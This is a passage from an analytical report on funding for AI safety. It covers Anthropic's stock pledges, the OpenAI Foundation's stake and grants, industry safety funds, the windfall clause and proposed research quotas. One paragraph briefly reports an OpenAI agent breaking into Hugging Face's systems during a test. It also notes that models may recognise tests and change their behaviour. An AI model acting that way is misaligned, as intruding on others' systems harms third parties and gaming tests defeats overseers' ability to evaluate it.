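The inputs are reasonably close to what Anthropic has said. With the founders' pledge, the four groups come to about 3 billion shares, or just under 18% of the company before the listing, compared with Anthropic's own figure of roughly 20%. Shares that people had already given away or a different count of the founders' holdings might explain some of the gap. The founders may have made some of their promised gifts through the employee scheme, in which case those shares are counted twice. This can't change the total much, because the employee pledges cover less than a fifth as many shares as the founders' pledge.

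It is misleading to treat the $156 billion as money that charities could spend. Anthropic and its shareholders planned to sell 825 million shares at the listing, one of the largest in history. The three groups in TechCrunch's total hold about twice as many, and the founders have promised another 1.35 billion shares. If charities tried to sell all of these within a year or two, they would probably push the price down and receive much less than $156 billion. They could avoid this by selling slowly, but the price might fall for other reasons before they finished.

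By this calculation, a small group of early employees controls most of the employees' part. Everyone who qualifies for the three-to-one match received an offer before mid-May 2024. Anthropic had just over 800 employees in 2025, according to The Decoder, and some of them had joined after that date. The early group is therefore unlikely to exceed several hundred people, not counting those who have since left. Their pledges and the match on them account for about $59 billion at $95 a share, or more than three quarters of the employees' part. If 400 of them have pledged, each will direct nearly $150 million on average. The thousands of newer employees will direct much smaller sums, although many of those would still make a large difference to a small research group.

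These figures all exclude the Anthropic stake of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who were early investors. Their spokesperson told The New York Times that they had moved it into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit from it personally. They haven't disclosed which nonprofit. Given how much they already spend on AI safety, this stake might do more for the field than a much larger amount in the Public Benefit Fund.

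### How much could go to AI safety

The Public Benefit Fund looks the least promising. Its first announced commitment is $200 million to study and address AI's effect on workers, which is 0.25% of the fund's value at $95. Anthropic made this promise before it created the fund, so it isn't strong evidence of what the fund will do with the rest. But the company raised the labour market again when it explained why it wanted a fund, and said that "bolder approaches may be needed."

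Direct payments to the public could use up any sum. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, recommended giving the shares to the public. Divided among some 340 million Americans, $80 billion would come to about $235 each. Many voters would find it harder to see the point of research on AI's dangers than of a cheque, and if Anthropic even partly adopts this approach, there may be little left for that research.

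The employees' money is a better prospect. TechCrunch's interviews with staff and institutions suggested that much of it would go to organisations with ties to effective altruism and to AI safety research. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for one effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory combined. Dozens of employees, perhaps hundreds, have probably signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Thirty is a small fraction of the 5,300 staff Anthropic had by the autumn, but the early employees hold most of the pledged stock, and they chose Anthropic when it was much smaller and talked a lot about safety. They are probably more interested in safety than the average engineer who joined last year.

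Ties to effective altruism don't guarantee that the money will go to AI safety, though, because the movement has always supported other causes too. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which directs donors to charities that provide malaria nets and vaccines. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money to arrive for this kind of work. Peter Singer, whose philosophy helped inspire the movement, sees the new fortunes as a rare chance to reduce extreme poverty. Charities working on these other causes are preparing for the money. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has built up its supply of mobile phones so that it can pay more people. The head of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, has already met a couple of Anthropic employees.

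Poverty charities have an advantage when someone wants to give away a lot of money quickly. GiveDirectly can spend another $100 million by sending more cash to more households, which is mostly logistics. An AI safety organisation would have to hire more researchers, and there may not yet be enough qualified people. A donor who cares equally about both causes could sensibly give more to poverty charities.

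Some donors will prefer to give to political causes, and none of the charitable totals include those donations. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety regulation. By March 2026, employees had given about $400,000 to the campaigns of four politicians with similar views. These amounts are small compared with the pledges, but donors who think new laws would do more good than new research may give a growing share to politics, even though those donations get no match or tax deduction.

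The founders' intentions are the hardest to guess. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, remembers discussing with Dario Amodei, when they were doctoral students, how to find the charitable causes that do the most good. Amodei and another founder, Jack Clark, have publicly signed the Giving What We Can pledge. A third founder, Ben Mann, wrote in 2019 about why he identified as an effective altruist. The Amodeis have since distanced themselves from the movement. This suggests that several founders take charity seriously, but it is little evidence of how they would weigh AI safety against malaria.

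The first gifts around the time of the listing went elsewhere. Anthropic gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco from its own money, not the fund. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at least one co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. Such gifts make sense for a company that needs goodwill from the city and federal governments, so they are probably weak evidence of where the larger sums will go.

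Even a small share of the employees' money would greatly increase funding for AI safety. If all the current pledges go through at $95 a share and employees direct a twentieth of the resulting $75 billion to AI safety, the field would get about $3.8 billion. That is more than the $3.5 billion in Manifund's record of nearly two decades of giving. Spread over ten years, it would be about $380 million a year, equal to most of what donors gave in 2025. If the founders also gave a twentieth of their $128 billion, that would add $6.4 billion. At the February 2026 share price, a twentieth of the employees' and founders' money combined would be only about $2.8 billion.

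Some safety groups will refuse the money because the donors own stock in a company that the groups study.

### How earlier founders kept such promises

There is no close precedent for seven founders promising most of their wealth while still running the company. Among earlier technology founders, Bill Hewlett and Bill Gates both created very large foundations, while Steve Jobs reportedly never took up public philanthropy. Billionaires of their generation rarely turned to charity until long after their companies had listed, and often waited until they retired.

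David Callahan, who founded the news site Inside Philanthropy, thinks Facebook's founders changed this. Moskovitz and Mark Zuckerberg both set up giving organisations with their wives around the time Facebook listed, in the middle of their careers. Moskovitz and Tuna are the more encouraging example for AI safety. Coefficient Giving and its predecessor have directed more than $8 billion since 2014, most of it from the couple. But Moskovitz had left Facebook well before it listed, whereas Anthropic's founders still have a company to run, at what they believe is a critical moment for the technology.

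Delay is probably the greatest threat to their pledge in the next few years. Callahan told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly or not at all in the early years, mostly because "they're busy" and because it takes time to work out what to do with so much money. Kat Rosqueta, who runs the Center for High Impact Philanthropy at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly said that people who have worked hard in one part of the technology industry have seldom had time to learn about the problems their money could help solve. Someone in this position could give very little for ten years without breaking a promise. If the most dangerous AI systems arrive within that decade, the delay would matter almost as much to AI safety as a broken promise, whereas a malaria charity would lose less by waiting.

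Others worry that donors will change their minds. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of effective altruism, pointed out that people in the movement have long feared "value drift", the weakening of someone's commitments over the years, and that it has happened to some leading figures. The Giving What We Can pledge isn't legally binding, so it offers no protection against this. Callahan still expects Anthropic's employees to honour most of their pledges, partly because he can't see what else they would do with so much money. So does the Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar, whose view is notable because he has criticised the movement harshly. Both men are well informed, but these are only their opinions.

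The employees have more reason to keep their promises than earlier technology donors had. An early employee who breaks a pledge of 1,000 shares also deprives her chosen charity of the 3,000 shares Anthropic would have added, which most people would find hard to justify. The founders made their promise publicly, but nobody has described a similar penalty for them if they delay.

So far the employees have given away only a small part of the 242 million shares they pledged. In August they donated between 9 million and 28 million shares, or between 4% and 12% of the pledged total. That is a good start for a single month before the company had listed.

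## The OpenAI Foundation and its stake in OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, holds nearly all of OpenAI's charitable money, whereas Anthropic's will pass through a company fund, seven founders and thousands of employees. The foundation owns a large part of OpenAI and also controls it, so its board is responsible both for how OpenAI builds AI and for a fortune meant partly to protect people from AI's dangers.

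### From research laboratory to shareholder

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, with Elon Musk among its early backers. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors. Observer describes this subsidiary as "capped-profit", meaning that investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

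The nonprofit's expenses then fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, an Associated Press report published by WTOP. In 2024 the nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions, while the business it controlled was one of the most valuable start-ups in the world.

OpenAI wanted a more ordinary structure, with fewer limits on what investors could earn. It spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. During the talks it appointed a temporary advisory board, which included the labour leader Dolores Huerta. The board, whose advice was not binding, recommended giving the nonprofit much more money and asking communities how AI was affecting them before deciding on grants.

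When the restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The foundation received 26% of the shares, which replaced its old claim on profits above the cap. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the company and the foundation, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the foundation would also receive more shares if the company's valuation reached a certain milestone.

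The foundation's control of OpenAI comes from the terms of the restructuring, which left the nonprofit's board in charge of the business. Its 26% stake alone would not give it control, because other shareholders could easily outvote it. The foundation is therefore much more powerful, at least formally, than an ordinary charity with a large block of shares.

### Why the published values differ

Published valuations of the foundation's stake range from about $130 billion to $220 billion. They are based on different dates and ownership percentages, and one includes shares the foundation doesn't yet own.

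| Value of the stake | Value of OpenAI | Foundation's share | 5% of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $130bn, October 2025 | $500bn | 26% | $6.5bn |
| $167bn, end of 2025 | about $540bn | 26%, plus rights to more shares | $8.4bn |
| $180bn, 2026 | about $720bn or $850bn | about 25% or 21% | $9bn |
| $220bn, 2026 | about $850bn | 26% | $11bn |

The $167 billion figure is the best documented of the later ones because it comes from the foundation's tax filing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) splits it into $140.2 billion of shares and $26.8 billion of rights to receive shares. If the foundation still owned 26%, those shares implied that OpenAI was worth about $540 billion, only a little more than in October. The rights account for most of the increase. They could be worth far more than $26.8 billion, or nothing if OpenAI never reaches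 the milestone.

The $220 billion figure assumes that the foundation kept its full 26% while investors raised OpenAI's value to about $850 billion. It is probably too high, because selling new shares reduces every existing owner's percentage. If a company with 100 shares issues another 20, for example, someone with 26 shares goes from owning 26% to less than 22%. The $180 billion figure would fit a stake that new investors had diluted to about 21% of an $850 billion company. It would also fit a quarter of a company worth about $720 billion, which may be OpenAI's value before counting the new investors' cash. The $40 billion difference between the two figures is about ten times what all donors recorded by Manifund have given to AI safety since 2007, so the percentage used in a headline estimate matters.

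### Promises and payments

The foundation's promises have grown much faster than its payments, although 2026 was a real change.

| Year | New promises | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None of comparable size | $7.6 million |
| 2025 | $50 million for community groups; $25 billion for health and AI resilience, with no date | About $41 million, nearly all of it to 208 community groups |
| 2026 | At least $1 billion within a year of March | $1 billion approved in eight months; several hundred million dollars paid |

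Nearly all of the 2025 money came from the People-First AI Fund, which gave $40.5 million to community groups. The grants averaged about $195,000. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reported that they supported work such as technology training for young people and mental health care for veterans. This work has little to do with preventing serious harm from advanced AI. Two grants from 2024, when the Foundation gave far less, were more relevant. An AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute received $1 million, and the University of California, Berkeley, received $950,000 for research on "superalignment", OpenAI's term for keeping AI systems much smarter than people under control. Together they made up about a quarter of that year's giving.

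The $25 billion commitment equals about 19% of the stake's value in October 2025. It covers health and AI resilience, and OpenAI hasn't published a split or a deadline. Spread over ten years, it would come to $2.5 billion a year. Spread over thirty, it would come to about $830 million a year, which is less than Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI and biological risks in 2026.

The March 2026 pledge was more useful to grantees because it had a timeframe. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* said the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in health, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a brief on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, reported that by early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.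 If that is right, the foundation met its target about four months early, counting approvals. Funders often pay large grants in instalments, so a gap between approvals and payments isn't a bad sign this early.

The foundation had announced about $655 million of this kind of spending by October:

- $250 million for research on AI and the economy
- more than $130 million for AI resilience
- more than $125 million for public health data
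- $100 million for research on Alzheimer's disease
- $50 million for a second round of community grants

*Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) explains that the data grants pay for scientific datasets that no single institution has enough reason to fund. One recipient, OpenADMET, will test whether AI models can predict how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules, which could help drug developers drop bad candidates sooner. The second round of community grants went to 163 groups in 35 states and Washington, D.C. The groups may spend the money as they like and don't have to use OpenAI's products, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

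In September OpenAI, the company, made a separate commitment of the same size, $1 billion, to help operators of essential services defend themselves against cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). This commitment is part of the company's budget, so it shouldn't be added to the foundation's grants.

### The AI Resilience programme

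Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's co-founders, heads AI Resilience, the part of the foundation that matters most for AI safety. He moved to the foundation in March 2026 after more than a decade at the company, where he led its early robotics work and started the team behind its reasoning models.

In June, Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* set out four areas for the programme. The first is biology, where he wants defences that work against many pathogens, because nobody can know which one an attacker would choose. Examples include better protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and earlier detection of outbreaks. The second is cyber defence, where the programme will concentrate on important institutions that can't afford to protect themselves as well as large companies can. The third is model safety, which covers independent testing, public infrastructure for checking whether companies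 deploy their systems safely, and alignment research. The fourth is AI's effect on young people, starting with independent research on where the technology helps or harms their development.

Zaremba counts AI's economic effects, including those on jobs, as part of the wider resilience agenda, but the foundation runs a separate programme for them because of the size of the work.

Zaremba said in June that the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants. He did not name the recipients or say how the money would be split between the four areas. In late September, the OpenAI Foundation still presented his June post as the latest news on the programme. If the areas received equal amounts, model safety would get about $33 million. That would be valuable to a field this small, but it is roughly an eighth of what the foundation promised for research on the economy. Even if model safety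 received all $130 million, it would get only slightly more than the health datasets.

The foundation has approved several hundred million dollars beyond what it had announced by October, and some of that may be for more resilience grants. Manifund's guess of $250 million for the foundation's AI safety giving in 2026 is therefore possible, but it looks too high for work on advanced models alone.

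The emphasis on resilience also reflects a change in how some people at OpenAI think about the problem. Zaremba writes that the early team believed the outcome depended mainly on technical alignment, but he now sees alignment as only one part of what is needed. He compares AI to fire and electricity, which became safe through building codes, insulated wires and independent testing laboratories. He told Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, "There is no way to align fire," and added that even the safest possible OpenAI models wouldn't solve the problem of lost jobs.

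Zaremba is right that a perfectly obedient model could still help someone make a pathogen or put people out of work. The comparison with fire is much weaker for dangers that come from the models themselves, because an AI system, unlike a fire, may recognise a test and change its behaviour to pass it. In July 2026 one of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Stronger defences at Hugging Face might have prevented this, but so might better behaviour by the agent. Zaremba clearly takes the danger from models themselves seriously, since his description of model safety includes systems that break out and deceive people, but we can't yet tell from his published budget how high a priority it is.

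### What a 5% payout would take

If the 5% rule for private foundations applied to the OpenAI Foundation, the foundation would have to pay out $8.4 billion a year based on the value in its tax filing, or between $6.5 billion and $11 billion based on the other valuations. Its grants in 2025 came to about 0.025% of its assets.

The 5% minimum probably doesn't apply to the foundation, despite its name. For 2024 it filed a *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, a form whose heading excludes private foundations. Public charities, a separate category in American law, don't have to meet the minimum. Critics who want larger payments can fairly compare the foundation's payments with 5%, but they can't accuse it of breaking the rule.

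A 5% payout would immediately put the OpenAI Foundation among the largest private givers in the world. The Gates Foundation spent almost $8.5 billion in 2025. The four foundations of Warren Buffett's family, a close comparison, are due to receive shares in his company, Berkshire Hathaway, worth $163 billion by the end of 2034. They will then have to spend at least $8 billion a year on grants and running costs, according to *Γουόρεν Μπάφετ* (2026) in the Greek financial newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος.

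The OpenAI Foundation's shares have no public market, whereas Buffett's foundations can sell Berkshire shares on any trading day. To raise $11 billion a year, the Foundation would have to sell about 1.3% of OpenAI annually. It could look for buyers when OpenAI raises money or arranges a tender offer, but it would be competing with the company and with employees who also want to sell. OpenAI could buy the shares back, but it is still raising money and has better uses for its cash. If the Foundation gave shares directly to charities, they would have the same difficulty selling them.

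A large sale might also lower the price, especially if investors saw the company's controlling owner selling heavily. These are good reasons for the foundation not to pay out 5% immediately, but weaker reasons for paying out very little, because selling even 0.1% of OpenAI at that valuation would raise $850 million. A stock market listing would remove most of the difficulty. Anthropic and its shareholders planned to sell about $68 billion of stock at its listing, six times what the OpenAI Foundation would need in a year.

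The foundation would also need people to choose the grants. In March 2026 it was still looking for an executive director. Its head of life sciences, Jacob Trefethen, had overseen more than $500 million of grants at Coefficient Giving, about a seventeenth of $8.4 billion. Buffett's foundations already pay out $2.66 billion a year, and advisers expect that even those foundations will have to rethink how they make decisions.

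### Whether the public got enough

Some critics of the restructuring say the public should have received more. For its first decade OpenAI had a charitable mission, and under the capped-profit structure the nonprofit was due all profits above the caps on investors' returns. If AI becomes as profitable as OpenAI hopes, that claim might have been worth much more than its 26% stake. Musk made a broader accusation in a lawsuit, that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and others had betrayed the mission for profit. Musk runs a competing company, so he isn't neutral.

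Whether a 26% stake was a good trade for the nonprofit's old claim depends on how likely enormous profits were. If an investor had put in $10 million with returns capped at 100 times that amount, the nonprofit would have received nothing from that investor's share until the investor had earned $1 billion. With ordinary shares, the foundation gains as soon as the company becomes more valuable. The new stake is therefore almost always better than the old claim unless OpenAI earns extraordinary sums, in which case the old claim would have been better.

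OpenAI's best answer came from Taylor, who said the restructuring gave the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", whereas profits above the cap might have come only afterwards. This is a strong argument in AI safety, where delay does so much harm, but it holds only if the foundation spends early. A billion dollars of approved grants is about 0.6% of its assets at the end of 2025.

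Don Howard, who heads the James Irvine Foundation in California, called the foundation's first community grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money", quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. He said this before the $1 billion pledge, which partly addresses his criticism. Brian Mittendorf, who studies nonprofit accounting at Ohio State University, warned against looking only at the money, because he thinks it is equally important whether OpenAI's products serve humanity as the charity intended.

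This leads to the second complaint, that the foundation can't realistically oppose the company. Almost all of its wealth is OpenAI stock, which gives its board a reason to avoid anything that slows the company down. If the board delayed a dangerous model and the company lost a tenth of its value, a $220 billion stake would fall by $22 billion, far more than the foundation has ever given away. Taylor presents the link as an advantage, because the more OpenAI succeeds, the more the foundation can spend. Taylor leads the boards of both the foundation and the company, and several of the foundation's senior staff came from OpenAI.

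The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the restructuring anyway. OpenAI says it made several changes because of its discussions with them and is a better company as a result. The final agreement kept the nonprofit's board in charge, which is a serious safeguard because the board can order the company to stop, and no outside charity can do that. But the approval doesn't prove that 26% was the right share for the nonprofit, or that the directors would use their power when doing so would cost the company a lot of money.

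In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano to its board. He is an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. He has spent much of his career on the technical dangers of AI and understands them better than most charity directors could. He can't outvote the other directors, but he can make it harder for them to ignore a warning.

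## Money from company budgets, given freely or required by law

AI companies also pay for safety work directly from their budgets. This money can reach a research group quickly because it doesn't depend on a stock market listing or on a founder finding time for philanthropy. But the company decides what to support, and it can stop when its priorities change. Several people have therefore proposed contracts or laws that would make companies pay.

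### Grants for outside research

In 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million to outside researchers studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its announcement, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to university laboratories, nonprofits and individuals. Graduate students could win a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. One topic was whether a weak supervisor can reliably steer a stronger model, as people may one day have to. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI asked grantees for little more than a short email each quarter and public results at the end.

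OpenAI may have contributed at most $5 million to the grants. It ran them in partnership with Eric Schmidt, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, one of his philanthropic organisations.

Oxford's Department of Engineering Science's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) put the acceptance rate below 2%. A simple form and an open invitation to newcomers must have attracted many weak applications, so the rate doesn't measure how much good work went unfunded.

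OpenAI dissolved the team behind the programme in May 2024, six months before Oxford announced its grant. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had already left, as The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* recounts. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Existing grantees could finish their projects, but they had lost the people at OpenAI who cared most about the results, and the company had no obligation to fund a second round.

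A shared fund depends less on any one company's continued support. In late 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founders of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropic partners, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* gives the fund's size as just over $10 million, of which more than $5 million went to 11 grantees in December 2025.

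One useful result is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio built to find out whether AI models could help someone do dangerous laboratory work with viruses, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes. Every developer needs to know this, but a test that one company built alone would be less convincing to its rivals and to regulators.

The fund has become less independent since it started. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran it until June 2025, when Meridian announced it was closing. The Forum, an association of AI companies, then took over, and it now decides which outside researchers get money to examine those companies' models. It may choose well, but a researcher who wants to publish findings that embarrass those companies has more reason to hesitate than before.

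The Alignment Project gives companies less say over which grants are made. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched it in July 2025 with £15 million from several governments, foundations and companies. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic supplied computing power, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. OpenAI later gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the £27 million the project had raised by then, saying it wanted to support ideas that researchers can pursue outside the leading companies. The institute picked the first 60 projects from more than 800 applications. A member of OpenAI's board sits on the project's advisory board, but this is still the best of the three arrangements because a company that dislikes one grantee's findings can't easily cut off that grantee alone.

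All three programmes are small. Together they total about $56 million, including everything governments and philanthropists put in. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $4 million an hour in the year to September 2026, so the company took in $56 million about every 14 hours.

### A billion dollars in credits

OpenAI's $1 billion for cyber defence is about 18 times as large as those three programmes combined, but it is in-kind support, meaning help in the form of software access, computing credits or staff time instead of cash. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI promises training, technical help and subsidised access to Daybreak, its cyber defence service. Priority recipients include water utilities, electricity grids, local governments and community banks, and OpenAI wants recipients to use the whole sum within six months. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion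 behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) called it "credit against OpenAI's own products."

In December 2026, in a scheme with Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI offered each eligible customer $50,000 of credits that expire at the end of March 2027. Suppose a town's water department receives them. OpenAI sells the basic version of Daybreak to government bodies at half the standard commercial price, so the town could have bought the same service for $25,000. If its two busy engineers use only 40% of the credits before they expire, the town has received a service it could have bought for $10,000. If running the models costs OpenAI a third of the standard price, the company has spent less than $7,000. With $50,000 in cash, the town could have hired a contractor to repair the faults it already knew about.

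The usage and running-cost figures are invented, but the half-price offer is real. OpenAI hasn't explained what price it used to arrive at $1 billion, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* pointed out. The true cost to OpenAI could be a small fraction of that amount.

Credits are worth much more to someone who would have bought the service anyway. A safety researcher who spends $50,000 a year on experiments with OpenAI's models can use $50,000 of credits instead and spend the cash on a salary. Some credits also come with access that isn't on general sale. For example, OpenAI lets only approved organisations use Daybreak Red, which includes its specialised cyber models.

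Some evidence suggests that credits help in an emergency. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, access and technical help. OpenAI says the recipients' teams checked code and settings, wrote patches and confirmed that the patches worked while the water kept running. That is a good result for a small sum, but no independent party seems to have assessed it, and these utilities had an unusually strong reason to act.

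Most of the places on OpenAI's list are short of people who can act on what the software finds. The Next Web noted that Anthropic's Mythos model had found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in a month, faster than anyone could patch them, and that a rural water authority with a better scanner "still has the same two engineers." OpenAI's answer is the training, including a pilot with an organisation that shares cyber threat information among thousands of American public bodies. Help Net Security reported that the company hadn't disclosed how many defenders would be in the first group. If Daybreak grew from its 2,000 approved organisations to 20,000, they would get an average of $50,000 each in credits, and many would probably benefit more from a month of an experienced engineer's time.

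OpenAI announced the billion on the day it released GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated as a critical cyber risk under its own safety rules. A company that releases more dangerous tools arguably owes the public some protection, so part of the commitment looks like a cost of doing business. It is also good marketing, because a utility that organises its security around Daybreak will probably start paying when the credits run out. The patches are just as useful whatever OpenAI's motives, but a donor shouldn't assume that OpenAI has taken care of cyber defence.

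### Political gifts

Anthropic's $20 million for Public First Action is roughly twice what the companies and their partners put into the AI Safety Fund. The money pays for politics and won't directly fund safety research, but it could lead to laws that require every developer to do more.

If such a law made five companies each spend another $100 million a year on testing, the gift would need to raise the law's chance of passing by only four percentage points to produce an expected $20 million of extra testing every year. Nobody knows whether $20 million can do that. The law might also be badly designed, and opponents can easily portray any rule that Anthropic paid to promote as a way to hold back its competitors.

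Companies also pay for policy research. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, reported that OpenAI gave grants to organisations across the political spectrum, including the Tax Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute, to study AI's effects on the economy and society. Funding a broad range of groups is better than funding only allies, but some of these groups may later have to judge whether the government should tax OpenAI.

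### The windfall clause

A company could instead promise early on to give away part of any enormous profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed a binding contract of this kind and defined a windfall as profits so large that a company could only earn them through AI breakthroughs that transform the economy. A longer report with the same title followed in 2020.

The clause works like an income tax. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of the world's yearly output, then a rising share of each band above that. Because the bands are tied to world output, ordinary inflation and growth don't trigger the clause. The table converts the bands into dollars, assuming the world produces roughly $120 trillion a year.

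| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in dollars | Share of the profit in this band that the company owes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120bn | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120bn to $1.2tn | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2tn to $12tn | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12tn | 50% |

Anthropic would owe nothing today. Even if all of its $35 billion in yearly revenue were profit, it would be less than a third of the way to the first threshold. Its profits would have to be about 34 times that revenue to reach the 20% band. The most profitable technology companies already earn profits on the order of the first threshold. A company with a profit of $150 billion would owe 1% of the $30 billion above the threshold, or $300 million, which is only 0.2% of its profit.

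The paper's example is set in 2060, when a company makes a profit of $5 trillion and the world economy produces $268 trillion. The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion of profit, $24 billion on the next $2.41 trillion, and $464 billion on the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is about $488 billion a year, just under a tenth of the profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors could legally sign such a contract because American courts judge a company's gifts by their likely cost at the time. They compare it with the share options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which looked reasonable for a company that investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year and later brought him more than $5.3 billion. For a company with a 1% chance of the $5 trillion profit, they calculated that the clause would have an expected cost of about $650 million, after discounting future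 payments to 2019 at roughly 10% a year. That was only about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

This argument was stronger in 2019 than it is now. Investors who value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion must think that very large profits are a serious possibility. If the chance of such profits is 20%, the expected cost in the paper's example would be about $13 billion, and more if the profits came before 2060. A board can still sign, especially in a public benefit corporation, but it would be giving up possible profits that its shareholders now count on.

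O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a company might avoid paying through loopholes or clever accounting. It could, for example, split up. A single company with a profit of $2.4 trillion would owe about $251 billion, whereas two companies with half that profit each would owe less than $22 billion in total. A careful contract could count related companies together, but it would be harder to deal with a company that spends all its income on new data centres and reports little profit for years. O'Keefe and colleagues expect good drafting to solve part of the problem, but concede that the clause alone can't stop a company from breaking its word.

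OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was the closest real equivalent to a windfall clause. The company dropped it after six years, before any windfall arrived, and two attorneys general agreed to the change. Such a clause would need an outside party with the right to sue and no reason to settle cheaply.

Many people would prefer to tax the profits and let elected governments spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but argue that a clause needs only the consent of individual companies, while a large tax needs a political majority. They add that money from a clause can be spent across borders, while most tax revenue stays in one country. *Democratising AI* (2023) also treats the clause as a middle way. O'Keefe and colleagues left open who would distribute the money, a choice that would matter a great deal if a single company owed hundreds of billions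 a year.

The clause is a reasonable way to share AI's benefits, but a poor way to pay for AI safety. The large payments start only after AI has transformed the economy, by which time the most dangerous systems may already exist.

### A third of research budgets

A quota would make companies spend the money much earlier. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 24 co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety.

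The proposed list of work that should count towards the quota includes making models honest, making them reliable in unfamiliar situations, understanding how they work inside and testing them for dangerous abilities. Most of this work also helps to sell products. Suppose a company has a research budget of $12 billion, so its quota is $4 billion. It already spends $1 billion on safety, and its lawyers decide that the $2 billion it already spends on making its chatbot more reliable also counts. The company then needs only $1 billion of new spending to meet its quota.

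Even that would be more than half of what Manifund expects all donors to give in 2026. A slightly more generous definition would have reduced the new spending to zero.

OpenAI set itself a smaller quota in 2023, when it promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. Fortune (2024) reported that the company never kept this promise. Nobody outside the company could check how much the team received, and no one could force the company to provide more. OpenAI was also growing fast, so a fifth of the computing power it had secured by 2023 would soon have been a much smaller share of its total.

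A legal quota with outside auditors would be harder to ignore. Tax authorities already decide what qualifies as research when companies claim tax credits for it, so auditors could probably enforce a rough definition of safety research. They would face constant disputes about work that serves both safety and other goals. Bengio and his co-authors made an appeal and did not provide the detailed rules that a law would need.

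A quota also leaves the money under the companies' control. Supporters can fairly say that some safety work is only possible inside the companies, because their researchers have the newest models and far more computing power than any university. But these researchers can't always publish what they find, and their employer can move them to another project. A quota wouldn't replace independent funding, though it might let donors stop paying for work the companies should do themselves.

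The larger effect of a quota might be to slow AI development. A company that moves a third of its research budget to safety has less left for building more powerful models, which many safety advocates would welcome. The companies would object that rivals in countries without a quota would catch up. This objection is serious if only one country imposes a quota, but much weaker if countries agree on one internationally.

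### A public stake in the companies

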